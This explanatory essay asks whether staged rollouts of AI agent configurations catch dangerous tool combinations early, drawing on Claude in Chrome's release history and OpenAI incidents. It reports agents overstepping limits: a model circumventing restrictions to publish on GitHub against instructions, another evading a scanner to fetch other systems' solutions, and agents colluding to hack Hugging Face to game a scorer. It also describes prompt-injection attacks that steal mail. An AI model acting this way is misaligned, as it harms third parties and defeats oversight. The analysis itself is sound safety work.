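# Whether releasing AI agent configurations in stages reveals dangerous combinations early

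## The argument that combinations of agent abilities also arrive gradually

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by opening web pages, running code, reading a mailbox or filling in a form. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic add these abilities over time, and often give a new one to a small group before releasing it to everyone. Some dangers arise only when several abilities are on at once, and the worry is that many people will have a dangerous combination before anyone has tried it. Optimists answer that combinations also reach users gradually, through previews, limited betas and monitored use, so a harmful one will be discovered while few people are exposed to it.

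### One agent, several switches

An assistant that helps someone arrange a trip might read the person's email to find the dates, browse hotel sites, remember from earlier sessions that the person dislikes ground-floor rooms, and write the booking into a calendar. Each of these abilities is an affordance, meaning something the agent can do or reach because somebody has switched it on. A configuration consists of the model, its affordances, its permissions (such as whether it may pay without asking first) and the data it can reach. Two people who run the same model with different affordances are therefore running different configurations, and a safety test of one does not test the other.

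Many affordances arrive as connectors, which link the agent to an outside service, such as a mail provider, or to the user's own computer. Any developer can write one using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools and data to agents, so the travel assistant may use a hotel chain's booking tool that the model's maker has never seen.

Suppose one of the hotel pages contains hidden text instructing any agent that reads it to search the mailbox for messages from a bank and paste them into the enquiry form. This is prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in content an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. An agent that can both browse and read the mailbox can leak the messages if its model follows the hidden instructions. An agent that can browse but has no mailbox has nothing private to leak, and one that can read the mailbox but can neither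 browse nor send has no way to leak it. An interaction effect is behaviour or harm of this sort, which a combination of affordances produces but none of them produces alone.

A combination of abilities can cause harm without an attacker. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address. Each step passes its own permission check, but the document's contents still leak. The paper's remedy gives each piece of data a set of permitted destinations, which can shrink but never grow as the data moves from tool to tool. The rule relies on descriptions of the tools. When experts wrote them, it blocked every attack in the paper's tests, but with naive descriptions it blocked only 27.3 percent. The remedy therefore works about as well as people can foresee what each tool might do, and they lack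 that foresight when a combination is new. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a Columbia meeting on openness and AI safety, raises the same concern in a list of the ways agents differ from systems that only produce text or images.

### Counting the combinations

Ten affordances, each on or off, make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets. Without the empty set and the ten single affordances, 1,013 combinations remain, including 45 pairs and 120 triples. A developer who runs ten tests, one for each affordance alone, tests none of these combinations.

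Launching affordances one at a time helps less than it might seem. If users can switch each one on or off independently, the tenth adds 511 new combinations on its first day, because it can be combined with any non-empty set of the nine already available.

The count does overstate the problem. Most of those sets are probably uninteresting, and users will mostly choose a few of them. A single test with all ten switched on also includes every pair, so in principle it could expose an interaction between any two. In practice it might not, because an agent with ten tools may use only two or three on a given task. An extra tool can also hide a danger. For example, an assistant with a hotel chain's booking tool may never open the hostile web page that it would have opened with only a browser.

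Two formal papers conclude that even very thorough tests of a system's parts do not, in general, show that the whole is safe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a forbidden capability requires two others together. One agent has the first and another agent has the second, so neither can reach the forbidden capability alone, but they can when joined. A diagram whose arrows each run from one capability to one other cannot show that both are required, so a check on such a diagram misses the problem. The paper presents its counterexample as deliberately minimal. It proves that safe parts can form an unsafe whole, but does not indicate how often this happens.

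*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) goes further. It argues that no algorithm can predict whether an agent that couples a language model with a general computing device will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Bounding the context and running time makes the question decidable, but it is still PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows how to solve such problems efficiently in general.

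These are worst-case results, and an optimist can accept them. If nobody can certify a combination by analysis alone, someone has to run it to learn about it, and it makes sense to start with a few people.

### From iterative deployment to staged rollout

OpenAI has made a version of that case for years. In its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that what seems right in theory often plays out more strangely in practice. It therefore wanted to deploy weaker versions of its technology first, to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI generally smarter than humans. OpenAI also wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for instance because deployment was empowering malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race, but it did not specify a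 threshold for doing so.

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* extended the practice into a general view of AI development. It contrasts two views of how AGI will arrive. In the discontinuous view, AGI arrives in a leap, and developers can prepare only by treating today's systems with more caution than their apparent power seems to warrant. In the continuous view, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI had moved to the continuous view, in which, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It kept some narrower options for riskier models, such as constrained environments or access for trusted users only.

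The statement's example of discontinuous thinking was GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2019 and at first withheld over fears of misuse. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had taken part in the discussions about that release and disputed the account. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his description of what was in effect an early case of iterative deployment, in which OpenAI released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said that this approach did not depend on expecting AGI to arrive in a sudden jump.

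His larger complaint concerned the burden of proof. He thought the new account portrayed concerns as alarmist and made "just keep shipping" the default unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. That standard is especially hard to meet for combinations, because few people have used a combination early in a rollout, so evidence of a harmful interaction is bound to be thin. If only strong evidence can stop expansion, a small first stage will rarely provide enough to stop it.

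Nolan's article also helps distinguish iterative deployment from staged deployment. Iterative deployment means releasing a succession of systems and learning from how people use each one. Staged deployment means releasing one system to a small group, such as internal testers, and examining the results before releasing it to larger groups. A company that launches every new model to everybody on the same day can be deploying iteratively, but it is not deploying in stages. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and he doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little. The optimist's reply about combinations requires staged deployment, with the option to stop or reverse the release between stages.

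In 2022, people were already disputing whether going gradually helps at all when abilities arrive in jumps, in the comments under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky had argued in the list that problems which appear at high levels of intelligence may not show up at lower, safer ones. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied that it is much safer to raise the stakes, the time horizon and the autonomy a little at a time, and to use each agent to help supervise the next.

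A commenter writing as Vaniver answered that some abilities grow smoothly while others arrive in jumps. People memorise the times table gradually but can grasp the rules behind arithmetic all at once, and Vaniver guessed that a neural network which found those rules in training would suddenly multiply far more pairs of numbers than before. Schulman granted that abilities sometimes emerge abruptly but held that small steps are still better than a leap. Developers could, for example, limit how much work an agent does without close supervision, or how far its behaviour departs statistically from that of a known safe version. Vaniver agreed that small steps are safer but doubted that the option would be available in practice. Vaniver also argued that limiting the size of a change works against random error but perhaps not against something that is searching for a way through, because the danger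 can lie in one small part of the agent's behaviour. Yudkowsky responded by asking what a careful developer could accomplish in this gradual way before a careless competitor overtook it.

Combinations of affordances are lumpy in Vaniver's sense. Mailbox access is on or off, and when it is added to browsing, theft by way of a hotel page goes from impossible to possible in one step. The optimist therefore cannot base the case on abilities growing smoothly. But a staged rollout can gradually increase the number of people who have the combination. For example, a hundred users can have both mailbox access and browsing while everyone else has at most one of them. This argument is stronger than the one from a continuous world because it holds even when abilities arrive in jumps, but it requires much more of the release process. It also does not cover harms so large that a single session is one too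 many, which are the harms that worry Yudkowsky.

### The reply as five conditions

The argument about combinations, spelled out step by step, is a reconstruction. OpenAI's statements of 2023 and 2025 come close to it, though they concern successive models. So does Schulman's comment, which concerns autonomy, and so does OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), where the company credits limited internal use with exposing failures that its tests had missed. For staged release to reveal a dangerous combination early, five things have to be true:

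1. Few people use the combination before many do.
2. The combination that the provider later widens is the one that the small group tried.
3. The dangerous interaction appears at that small exposure, where exposure means the number of sessions in which a given configuration has actually been used.
4. Someone is looking for the interaction and recognises it.
5. Expansion waits, and the provider can withdraw the combination before serious harm.

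A dangerous combination gets through if any one of them fails. The travel assistant shows how each might.

An agent's maker may hold back mailbox access for months while testing it with staff. But a user who finds a mail connector built on MCP can add the same access in an afternoon, and if that user publishes the instructions, thousands may copy them within a week. This is third-party recombination, in which users, outside developers or agents themselves combine abilities that the model provider hasn't tried together. There may then be no stage at which only a few people have the combination, which is the basis for one of the two main objections to the optimist's reply.

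It can be hard to tell whether a general release is the same as the version tested, because the configuration can change while the product's name stays the same. Suppose the trial used last spring's model and showed a confirmation box before every payment, and most of the testers were software engineers. The general release has a newer model and an "always allow" button, and its users connect a mailbox they share with their parents.

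The other main objection is that a trial of a few thousand sessions will probably miss an interaction that occurs once in a hundred thousand. The frequency can also rise as the agent gains users. A criminal has little reason to plant hidden text on hotel pages for an assistant with a thousand users, and much more reason once it has ten million. A trial without incidents may mean that the combination is safe, or that nobody has tried to attack it yet.

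Someone then has to notice the harm. Providers rely on usage monitoring, which means analysing real sessions to learn what agents do and to detect harm. If an agent sends a stolen bank message out through an enquiry form, it may look like an ordinary enquiry in the logs. If the form belongs to a tool that another company runs, the model's provider may see only part of what happened. A reviewer who does spot the leak still has to trace it to the combination of browsing and mail, or the provider will fix the wrong thing.

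Finally, someone has to act on the finding, and Brundage's point about the burden of proof applies here. A provider can switch off a feature on its own servers, but it cannot recall an email an agent has already sent or a connector users have copied to their own machines.

The conditions need to hold only occasionally for staged release to catch some bad combinations that would otherwise have reached everyone. But the optimist's reply to the original worry makes the stronger claim that dangerous combinations will generally show up early enough, which requires all the conditions to hold at once for most of the combinations that matter.

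### What counts as a stage

Companies use several kinds of stage, and not every product passes through all of them:

- Internal use, in which the company's own staff run the feature. The company can observe a lot and can stop quickly, but its employees are unusual users.
- A research preview, an early public stage in which a provider offers an unfinished feature to a limited group and warns of its risks.
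- A limited beta, with a more finished feature and usually more people, still drawn from volunteers or from particular subscription plans.
- A percentage rollout, in which the provider switches the feature on for, say, one percent of accounts and then ten. If it picks the accounts at random, they resemble the rest of its users, and the other accounts serve as a comparison.
- General release.

The labels are looser in practice. Anthropic's *Available beta and research preview features* (2026) defines a research preview as a feature at an earlier stage of development that is more likely to change, and a beta as one stable enough for regular use. Neither definition limits the number of users. Anthropic adds that some features never graduate and that it sometimes removes those that don't work out, which is at least some evidence that it can reverse a staged release.

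On 23 April 2026 that list had nine entries (four research previews and five betas). They included Claude in Chrome, which works in the user's browser, a web version of the coding agent Claude Code, and integrations with Microsoft Word and the code-hosting site GitHub. Nine features make at most 36 usable pairs, because one of the nine only tracks usage, availability varies by plan, and some pairs may never be used in the same session. Each label applies to a single feature, so a subscriber who has the browser agent and the GitHub integration on together is using a pair that has no entry or release stage of its own. Anthropic may well test such pairs in-house, but the public labels don't show whether it does.

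### Slow adoption as a brake

Even if the provider shows no restraint, there is another reason to expect few users at first. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety concerns already strongly limit how fast AI is adopted in highly consequential tasks. They had compiled about 50 applications, such as criminal risk scoring, in which organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and make decisions based on those predictions. Most of these still used simple statistical models that are decades old.

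One of their cases shows why institutions are wary. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during validation the tool had been relying on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Self-driving cars are their example of caution working well. Developers improved the cars over two decades by driving them in gradually more realistic conditions, and safety limited how far each round could expand on the last.

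Narayanan and Kapoor also separate availability from use. A company can put software on a billion devices overnight, but people take time to change their habits. According to a survey the two cite, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The forum essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that such arguments rely on conveniently chosen relative measures, and that something can be predictable without being continuous.

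Adoption of combined abilities is probably slowed more in some settings than in others. A hospital that wants an agent to read patient records and send messages will go through procurement, lawyers and perhaps a regulator. Someone who wants an agent to read a private mailbox and send messages from it clicks "allow" twice. We can't infer much about that kind of personal use from evidence on regulated, high-consequence work. The survey is also two years old, which is a long time given how quickly agents change.

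### How sharply a new tool can change behaviour

An experiment from March 2026 gives some idea of what a provider might see when it switches on an affordance. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two models requests to move money in a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting larger sums to avoid the cap. Each model received the same prompts and rules, first without tools and then with a working transfer tool. Some requests were straightforward, while others were ambiguous, needed arithmetic, claimed special authority or described an emergency.

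Llama 3.1 never broke the rules in its text answers when it had no tools, but with tools it broke them, or tried to, in 12 percent of the emergency requests, 63 percent of the plain ones and 85 percent of the ambiguous ones. Yu and colleagues also give a worked example in which a model they don't name refused in text to send $2,000, but made two transfers of $1,000 once the tool was available.

There are several reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, the two models tested, are old open models, well behind the agents that companies sell in 2026. The abstract reports that both models complied perfectly in text, but the results give Mistral violation rates of 2 to 18 percent on three kinds of request. The rates with tools include attempts that the simulated bank blocked. In the worked example, the same prompt led to two transfers of $1,000 when the bank allowed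 violations and one of $2,000 when it blocked them, which is odd for a model running deterministically on supposedly identical inputs. Most importantly, the experiment tests the addition of tools to a model that had none, not an interaction between affordances.

A small trial would catch a failure that occurs in 63 percent of plain requests within the first few sessions, and staged release would deal with it easily. Mistral's failures would be harder to catch. With tools, it broke no rules on plain requests but broke them in 76 percent of the ambiguous ones, where the prompt disguised the transfer as an internal adjustment. However many testers there were, they would have reported a safe agent if they made only plain requests. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that a long run of compliant sessions in ordinary use can leave users and providers overconfident, because the failures appear only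 under particular conditions.

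## Claude in Chrome: from 1,000 testers to general release, 2025–2026

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model Claude read the open page, click, type and fill in forms, using accounts the user is already logged in to. It can therefore both read untrusted pages and reach private data, the combination that made the travel assistant dangerous. Anthropic took a year to move it from 1,000 testers to general release and published test results along the way, so it is the fullest public example of a configuration released in stages.

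### A year of expansions

The pilot began in late August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to Max, a premium plan, who joined through a waitlist. Anthropic said in *Piloting Claude in Chrome* that it still had vulnerabilities to fix before a general release and would expand access gradually as its safety measures improved. Its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) list the next four steps, and its blog index dates the general release to 26 August 2026.

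| Date | Who had access | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | First public version |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks that continue when the user switches tabs |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | New default model, work across several tabs, built-in knowledge of Gmail, Slack and other sites |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers (beta) | Scheduled tasks, approval of a whole plan at once, choice of three models |
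| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans (beta) | Links to Claude Code and the desktop app, recorded workflows |
| 26 August 2026 | All paid plans (general release) | Automatic approval of actions that a classifier judges safe |

The extension did start with few users, but the small stages were short, and the first tenfold increase came after three weeks. It also had a mass audience long before Anthropic called it generally available. When the security firm Koi described a flaw found during the beta, it said the extension had more than three million users.

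Each expansion also brought new features. On 24 November, for example, Anthropic gave all Max subscribers both scheduled tasks and the option to approve a plan once and let Claude finish it without asking again. Someone using both could have an agent working in their accounts overnight. The release notes contain no mention of a smaller group trying this combination first, although Anthropic's staff may well have.

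### The pilot's tests and Willison's objection

Anthropic tested the extension with 123 prompt injection cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new protections, 23.6 percent of attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's mail without asking. This attack requires an agent that can read and delete mail.

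Anthropic then gave Claude better instructions on sensitive data, blocked some categories of website, such as financial services, and began testing classifiers, which are programs trained to flag suspicious content. The attack success rate fell to 11.2 percent. Some attacks are specific to browsers and can use invisible form fields or instructions in a tab's title. On a separate set of four attack types of this kind, the success rate fell from 35.7 percent to zero.

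In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2 percent "still a catastrophic failure rate". He praised Anthropic's openness about the risks but could hardly imagine a good case for releasing such a tool without complete protection. He doubted that an extension like this could ever be safe, and he did not think ordinary users could be expected to judge the danger. Anthropic agreed that the rate was too high for a wide release and wanted to get it "much closer to zero" first.

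The 11.2 percent is the share of attacks that succeeded, not a share of sessions, and Anthropic measured it in an experimental "autonomous mode" that users had to choose. By default, Claude asked before high-risk actions such as purchases. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in 10,000 contains an attack and that 11.2 percent of attacks succeed. A thousand people running one session a day each would then suffer about one successful attack every three months, while three million would suffer about 34 a day. On those assumptions, a small pilot is defensible even at a success rate that would be intolerable if everyone had access. But the pilot would probably go its first three weeks without a successful attack to learn from.

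### Better results, then a harder test

In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers and published new test results. An automated attacker combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The tests compared old and new safeguards on the same four models, which makes them more informative than a before-and-after figure alone. Depending on the model, 7.6 to 11.1 percent of attacks succeeded with the safeguards from the August launch, and 1.4 to 2.4 percent succeeded with the improved ones. Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, had the lowest rate, at 1.4 percent with the improved safeguards. Anthropic added that even a 1 percent success rate was a meaningful risk.

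By the following August, the test first developed for the pilot had become too easy. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that none of the test's attacks succeeded against three newer models, even without additional safeguards, so the company retired the test. The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses.

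| Model | Safeguards | Successful attacks on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | None added | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Strongest available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5 | None added | 3.8% |
| Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5 | Current | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Current | 0.3% |

In the current safeguards, probes scan the content that reaches Claude and warn it about likely attacks. A classifier then compares each action Claude is about to take with what the user asked for, and blocks actions that don't match. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

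The results for Opus 4.5 suggest caution about relying on a good test score. In the November test, improved safeguards cut the share of attacks that succeeded against the model from 8.0 to 1.4 percent. On the later, harder test, the strongest safeguards available at the time cut it only from 17.6 to 16.7 percent. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic changed the grading and let the model reason at greater length in the later one, but the most likely explanation is that the November safeguards worked well against familiar attacks and poorly against stronger ones. When Anthropic expanded access to all Max subscribers, and a month later to all paid plans, its own figure for its best model was 1.4 percent, but the figure would have been about 17 percent against the attacks it collected later.

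The zeros from 2026 could turn out the same way, and Anthropic calls prompt injection a moving target. Outside tests support the claim of real progress, though they measure the models in general, not the extension. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on a single attempt, 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within a hundred. In another Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent against Opus 5.

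Repeated attempts matter for a staged release because a product with millions of users gives attackers many more chances than a pilot does. If every attempt were independent, a 4.7 percent chance of success would grow to 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after a hundred. The measured figures are lower, so some of the defences seem to hold however often attackers try.

### What the pilot contributed

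Anthropic keeps a library of prompt injection attacks drawn from its own automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library, which it uses to train later models and to improve the safeguards on products already in use. During training, Anthropic gives the model simulated web pages that contain injected instructions and rewards it for recognising and refusing them. An attack on one user could therefore help protect later users, which is how optimists hope staged release will work.

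The test results can't show how often that happened, because Anthropic changed the models, the safeguards and the tests between the pilot and general release. The harder test helps separate the effect of the models from that of the safeguards, since the fall from 17.6 to 3.8 percent without added safeguards must come from the newer model. But Anthropic uses the library to develop both models and safeguards, and an attack in it may have come from a pilot user or from a red-teamer who would have found it without any pilot.

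Anthropic's main announcements about the extension don't include a count of the attacks from each source or of the problems that pilot users ran into, so the pilot may have supplied dozens of new attacks or none. When the company opened the extension to all Max subscribers, it referred readers to its November article for "learnings from the pilot", but that article describes tests by an internal attacker and doesn't give the number of incidents among users. According to the article, human security researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks.

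Anthropic's argument for the pilot is still plausible. The company wrote that internal testing can't reproduce the full variety of what people ask for, which sites they visit and how hostile content appears there. A company can also use a pilot to learn about matters that have little to do with attacks, such as which permissions confuse people. Anthropic said it would use those lessons to design better controls, but in its announcements it doesn't attribute any particular control to the pilot.

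The best-documented discovery from the period came from outside Anthropic. On 26 December 2025, eight days after the extension reached all paid plans, Koi reported that any website could give Claude instructions as though the user had typed them. The attack required both a weakness in the extension and one in a component made by another company. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote that "Neither mattered alone." This was an interaction between software faults rather than between affordances.

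Anthropic confirmed the report within a day and fixed the extension on 15 January 2026. The other company fixed its component in February. This quick repair counts in favour of releasing a product while engineers are still watching it closely, but it is much weaker evidence that small stages reveal problems early. Either the weaknesses were already there in the autumn and the pilot missed them, or they arrived later in a version that no small group had tried first.

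CyberScoop reported a second case, in which the security firm LayerX told Anthropic about a flaw on 27 April 2026. Anthropic replied that it already knew of the problem, and on 6 May it issued a fix that LayerX called partial. The Cloud Security Alliance says both flaws are now closed.

### Testers with little to lose

For the pilot, Anthropic wanted trusted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting in their browser and whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It advised them to start with sites they trusted and to avoid financial, legal and medical ones. These precautions were responsible, given the agent's known weakness, but they also meant that the pilot tested the riskiest configurations least.

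If one in five subscribers used the extension in a browser logged in to a bank or medical portal, but only one in fifty pilot testers did, a random thousand subscribers would include 200 such people and the thousand-person pilot would include 20. The difference in harm could be even larger, because testers who follow the advice may have sensitive accounts but keep Claude away from them. A pilot with few incidents would therefore be weak evidence of what happens when Claude works beside an open bank account.

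The restrictions on the product have also changed since the pilot, when Anthropic blocked Claude from financial sites altogether. *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Anthropic's current guide, says Claude now asks for permission before opening one. The guide still strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents or process medical information, and recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. Some of the millions of subscribers will ignore that advice or never read it, and general release lets them use Claude with their financial accounts, a configuration that the pilot's rules excluded.

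Anthropic could have tested this part of the risk without exposing anyone's savings, for example with dummy bank accounts and paid testers, and it may have done so. Such a trial would have to be designed for the purpose, because adding more volunteers of the same kind would leave the same gap.

### Approval becomes automatic

The largest change at general release was that Claude now approves actions it judges safe, and a classifier checks them before they run. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* says the extension's side panel starts in this mode, though users can switch to approving actions themselves.

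According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, the company began running the panel as a session of Claude Cowork, its agent for longer tasks, shortly before general release. The browser agent could once act only through web pages, but it can now also use the services its user has connected and the user's saved skills (reusable instructions for particular jobs). On the day of general release, Anthropic announced another browser, built into its desktop app. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* says that this browser runs the same safeguards.

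Pilot users of the extension could choose autonomous mode, and from November 2025 subscribers could approve a plan and leave Claude to carry it out. In August 2026, working without step-by-step approval became the default, so it reached people who had never sought it out.

Anthropic replies that the mechanism had already run in another product. Claude Code has the same feature, called "auto mode". Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* records that it began as a research preview on the Team plan. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans on 14 August 2026, 12 days before the browser extension's general release.

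The company also had evidence that permission prompts protect people less than they seem to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of them. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, but the gap is very large.

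Use inside Anthropic revealed a dangerous interaction effect that didn't require an attacker. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead, and auto mode stopped it. The incident supports the view that staged release reveals dangerous combinations early, because it happened among staff, where the company could study it.

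Even so, a record in Claude Code doesn't fully settle the matter for a browser. A coding agent mostly works with files and commands, while the extension works inside logged-in accounts on pages that strangers can write. Anthropic says its published data on auto mode are specific to Claude Code. They include an independent evaluation in which none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's newer models. Some of those attacks involved a browser, but the evaluators built their own browser connection and did not test the safeguards in Anthropic's extension.

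The extension's prompt injection results partly fill this gap, because the figures of 0 to 0.3 percent come from tests with the automatic-approval classifier running. Anthropic had therefore tested the new combination against attackers before releasing it widely. Some people may also have used the combination earlier, because Claude Code has been able to work with the extension since December 2025. The public record shows no stage in which a small group used the browser with automatic approval as the default, followed by a report on what went wrong.

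On 27 August, one day after the extension's general release, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Claude Code's auto mode, which he claimed worked 80 percent of the time. The same attack would not necessarily work in the browser. But auto mode had been Claude Code's default for less than two weeks when Anthropic made the same mechanism standard in the extension, which left outsiders little time to find problems in Claude Code before the extension inherited them.

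## OpenAI's long-running model in limited internal use, 2026

Anthropic's automatic check stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public code-sharing site, but an OpenAI model succeeded in a similar attempt in 2026. OpenAI's account of its response, published on 20 July, is the strongest recent case for the view that staged release reveals dangerous combinations early. The company says it found failures while few people were using the model, paused access, and restored it only after building new safeguards.

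### A pause and a limited return

OpenAI designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. In May the company announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring, and it soon behaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had missed.

In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to publish on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions meant to keep it off outside sites. Earlier models had given up on publishing when they met the same restrictions.

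OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It turned the incidents into new evaluations, and found that models which did better on them also behaved more safely in later use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions, because its models had become worse at this as tasks grew longer.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

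OpenAI then ran the model again in a small set of situations where it had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out, so this seems to have been a lucky escape rather than a minor failure. OpenAI also noted that the model might not repeat its earlier misbehaviour when rerun, so an uneventful rerun may be weak evidence that the safeguards work. Still, OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

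The case fits four of the five conditions fairly well. Few people had the model, the failures appeared at that small scale, somebody recognised them, and OpenAI stopped access. The case doesn't test the fifth condition, that the configuration OpenAI later releases more widely is the one its staff tried, because the company had restored only limited access when it published its account.

Two details weaken the case somewhat. The contest entry came from an internal evaluation, not an employee's everyday work, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI learned from deployment and how much from more demanding tests. OpenAI also doesn't say how many employees or sessions were involved, so readers can't estimate how rare a failure this stage could have caught.

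The pause couldn't undo everything either. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one written by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The leaked training trick did no harm, but a customer's medical file would have been just as hard to recall.

The failure came from the model's greater persistence and was not, strictly speaking, an interaction between affordances, since earlier models had faced the same task and restrictions without getting out. But a configuration includes the model, so a set of affordances that was safe with last year's model may be unsafe with a more persistent one.

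### How acceptable steps add up

Many safeguards for agents check one action at a time. They block forbidden actions, refer sensitive ones to the user and allow the rest. In another of OpenAI's examples, the model noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to retrieve them. After a scanner blocked the first attempt, the model rearranged its work to avoid triggering the scanner and told the user that this was the purpose.

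Such a sequence can pass every check because the harm comes from the combination of steps. Reading a file, rewriting text and opening a connection are ordinary parts of programming. Whether they amount to a leak depends on what was in the file and where the connection leads, and a check of a single step doesn't cover both. The confidential summary in *ChainCaps* leaked in the same way.

Persistence makes this worse because each attempt gives the agent another chance to get past a check, and the agent can learn from each refusal.

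A session lasting several days has many more chances to go wrong than a short one, so ten employees may see failures that would otherwise take hundreds of testers to find. But each session can do more damage before anyone looks at it.

A monitor that follows the whole session can assess what the steps are leading to, but it takes more computing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that its expanded monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. A whole session may also be too small a unit to monitor, because if hundreds of agents divide the work among themselves, each session may contain only a fragment of the harm.

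### An internal test that reached another company

On 21 July, the day after publishing its account, OpenAI announced that during an internal test of their hacking ability, its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research later went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour.

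*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant to keep each one isolated from the others. Many of the exercises were unintentionally impossible, and agents given one of these began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a shared place to leave messages, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

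Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems.

The incident did not require an outside user. The usual argument for an internal stage is that the company bears the risk while it learns, but an agent that can reach the internet can pass that risk to people who never agreed to take part. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers.

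The test was also large. If each of the 1,000 people in Anthropic's first browser pilot had run one session a day, they would have produced 21,000 sessions in three weeks. OpenAI started a comparable number of agents, perhaps more, within a few days. A staged rollout limits harm by limiting the number of users, but a single research team can now run as many sessions as a small public launch. Running that many sessions makes a test good at finding rare failures, but also means it can do a lot of harm.

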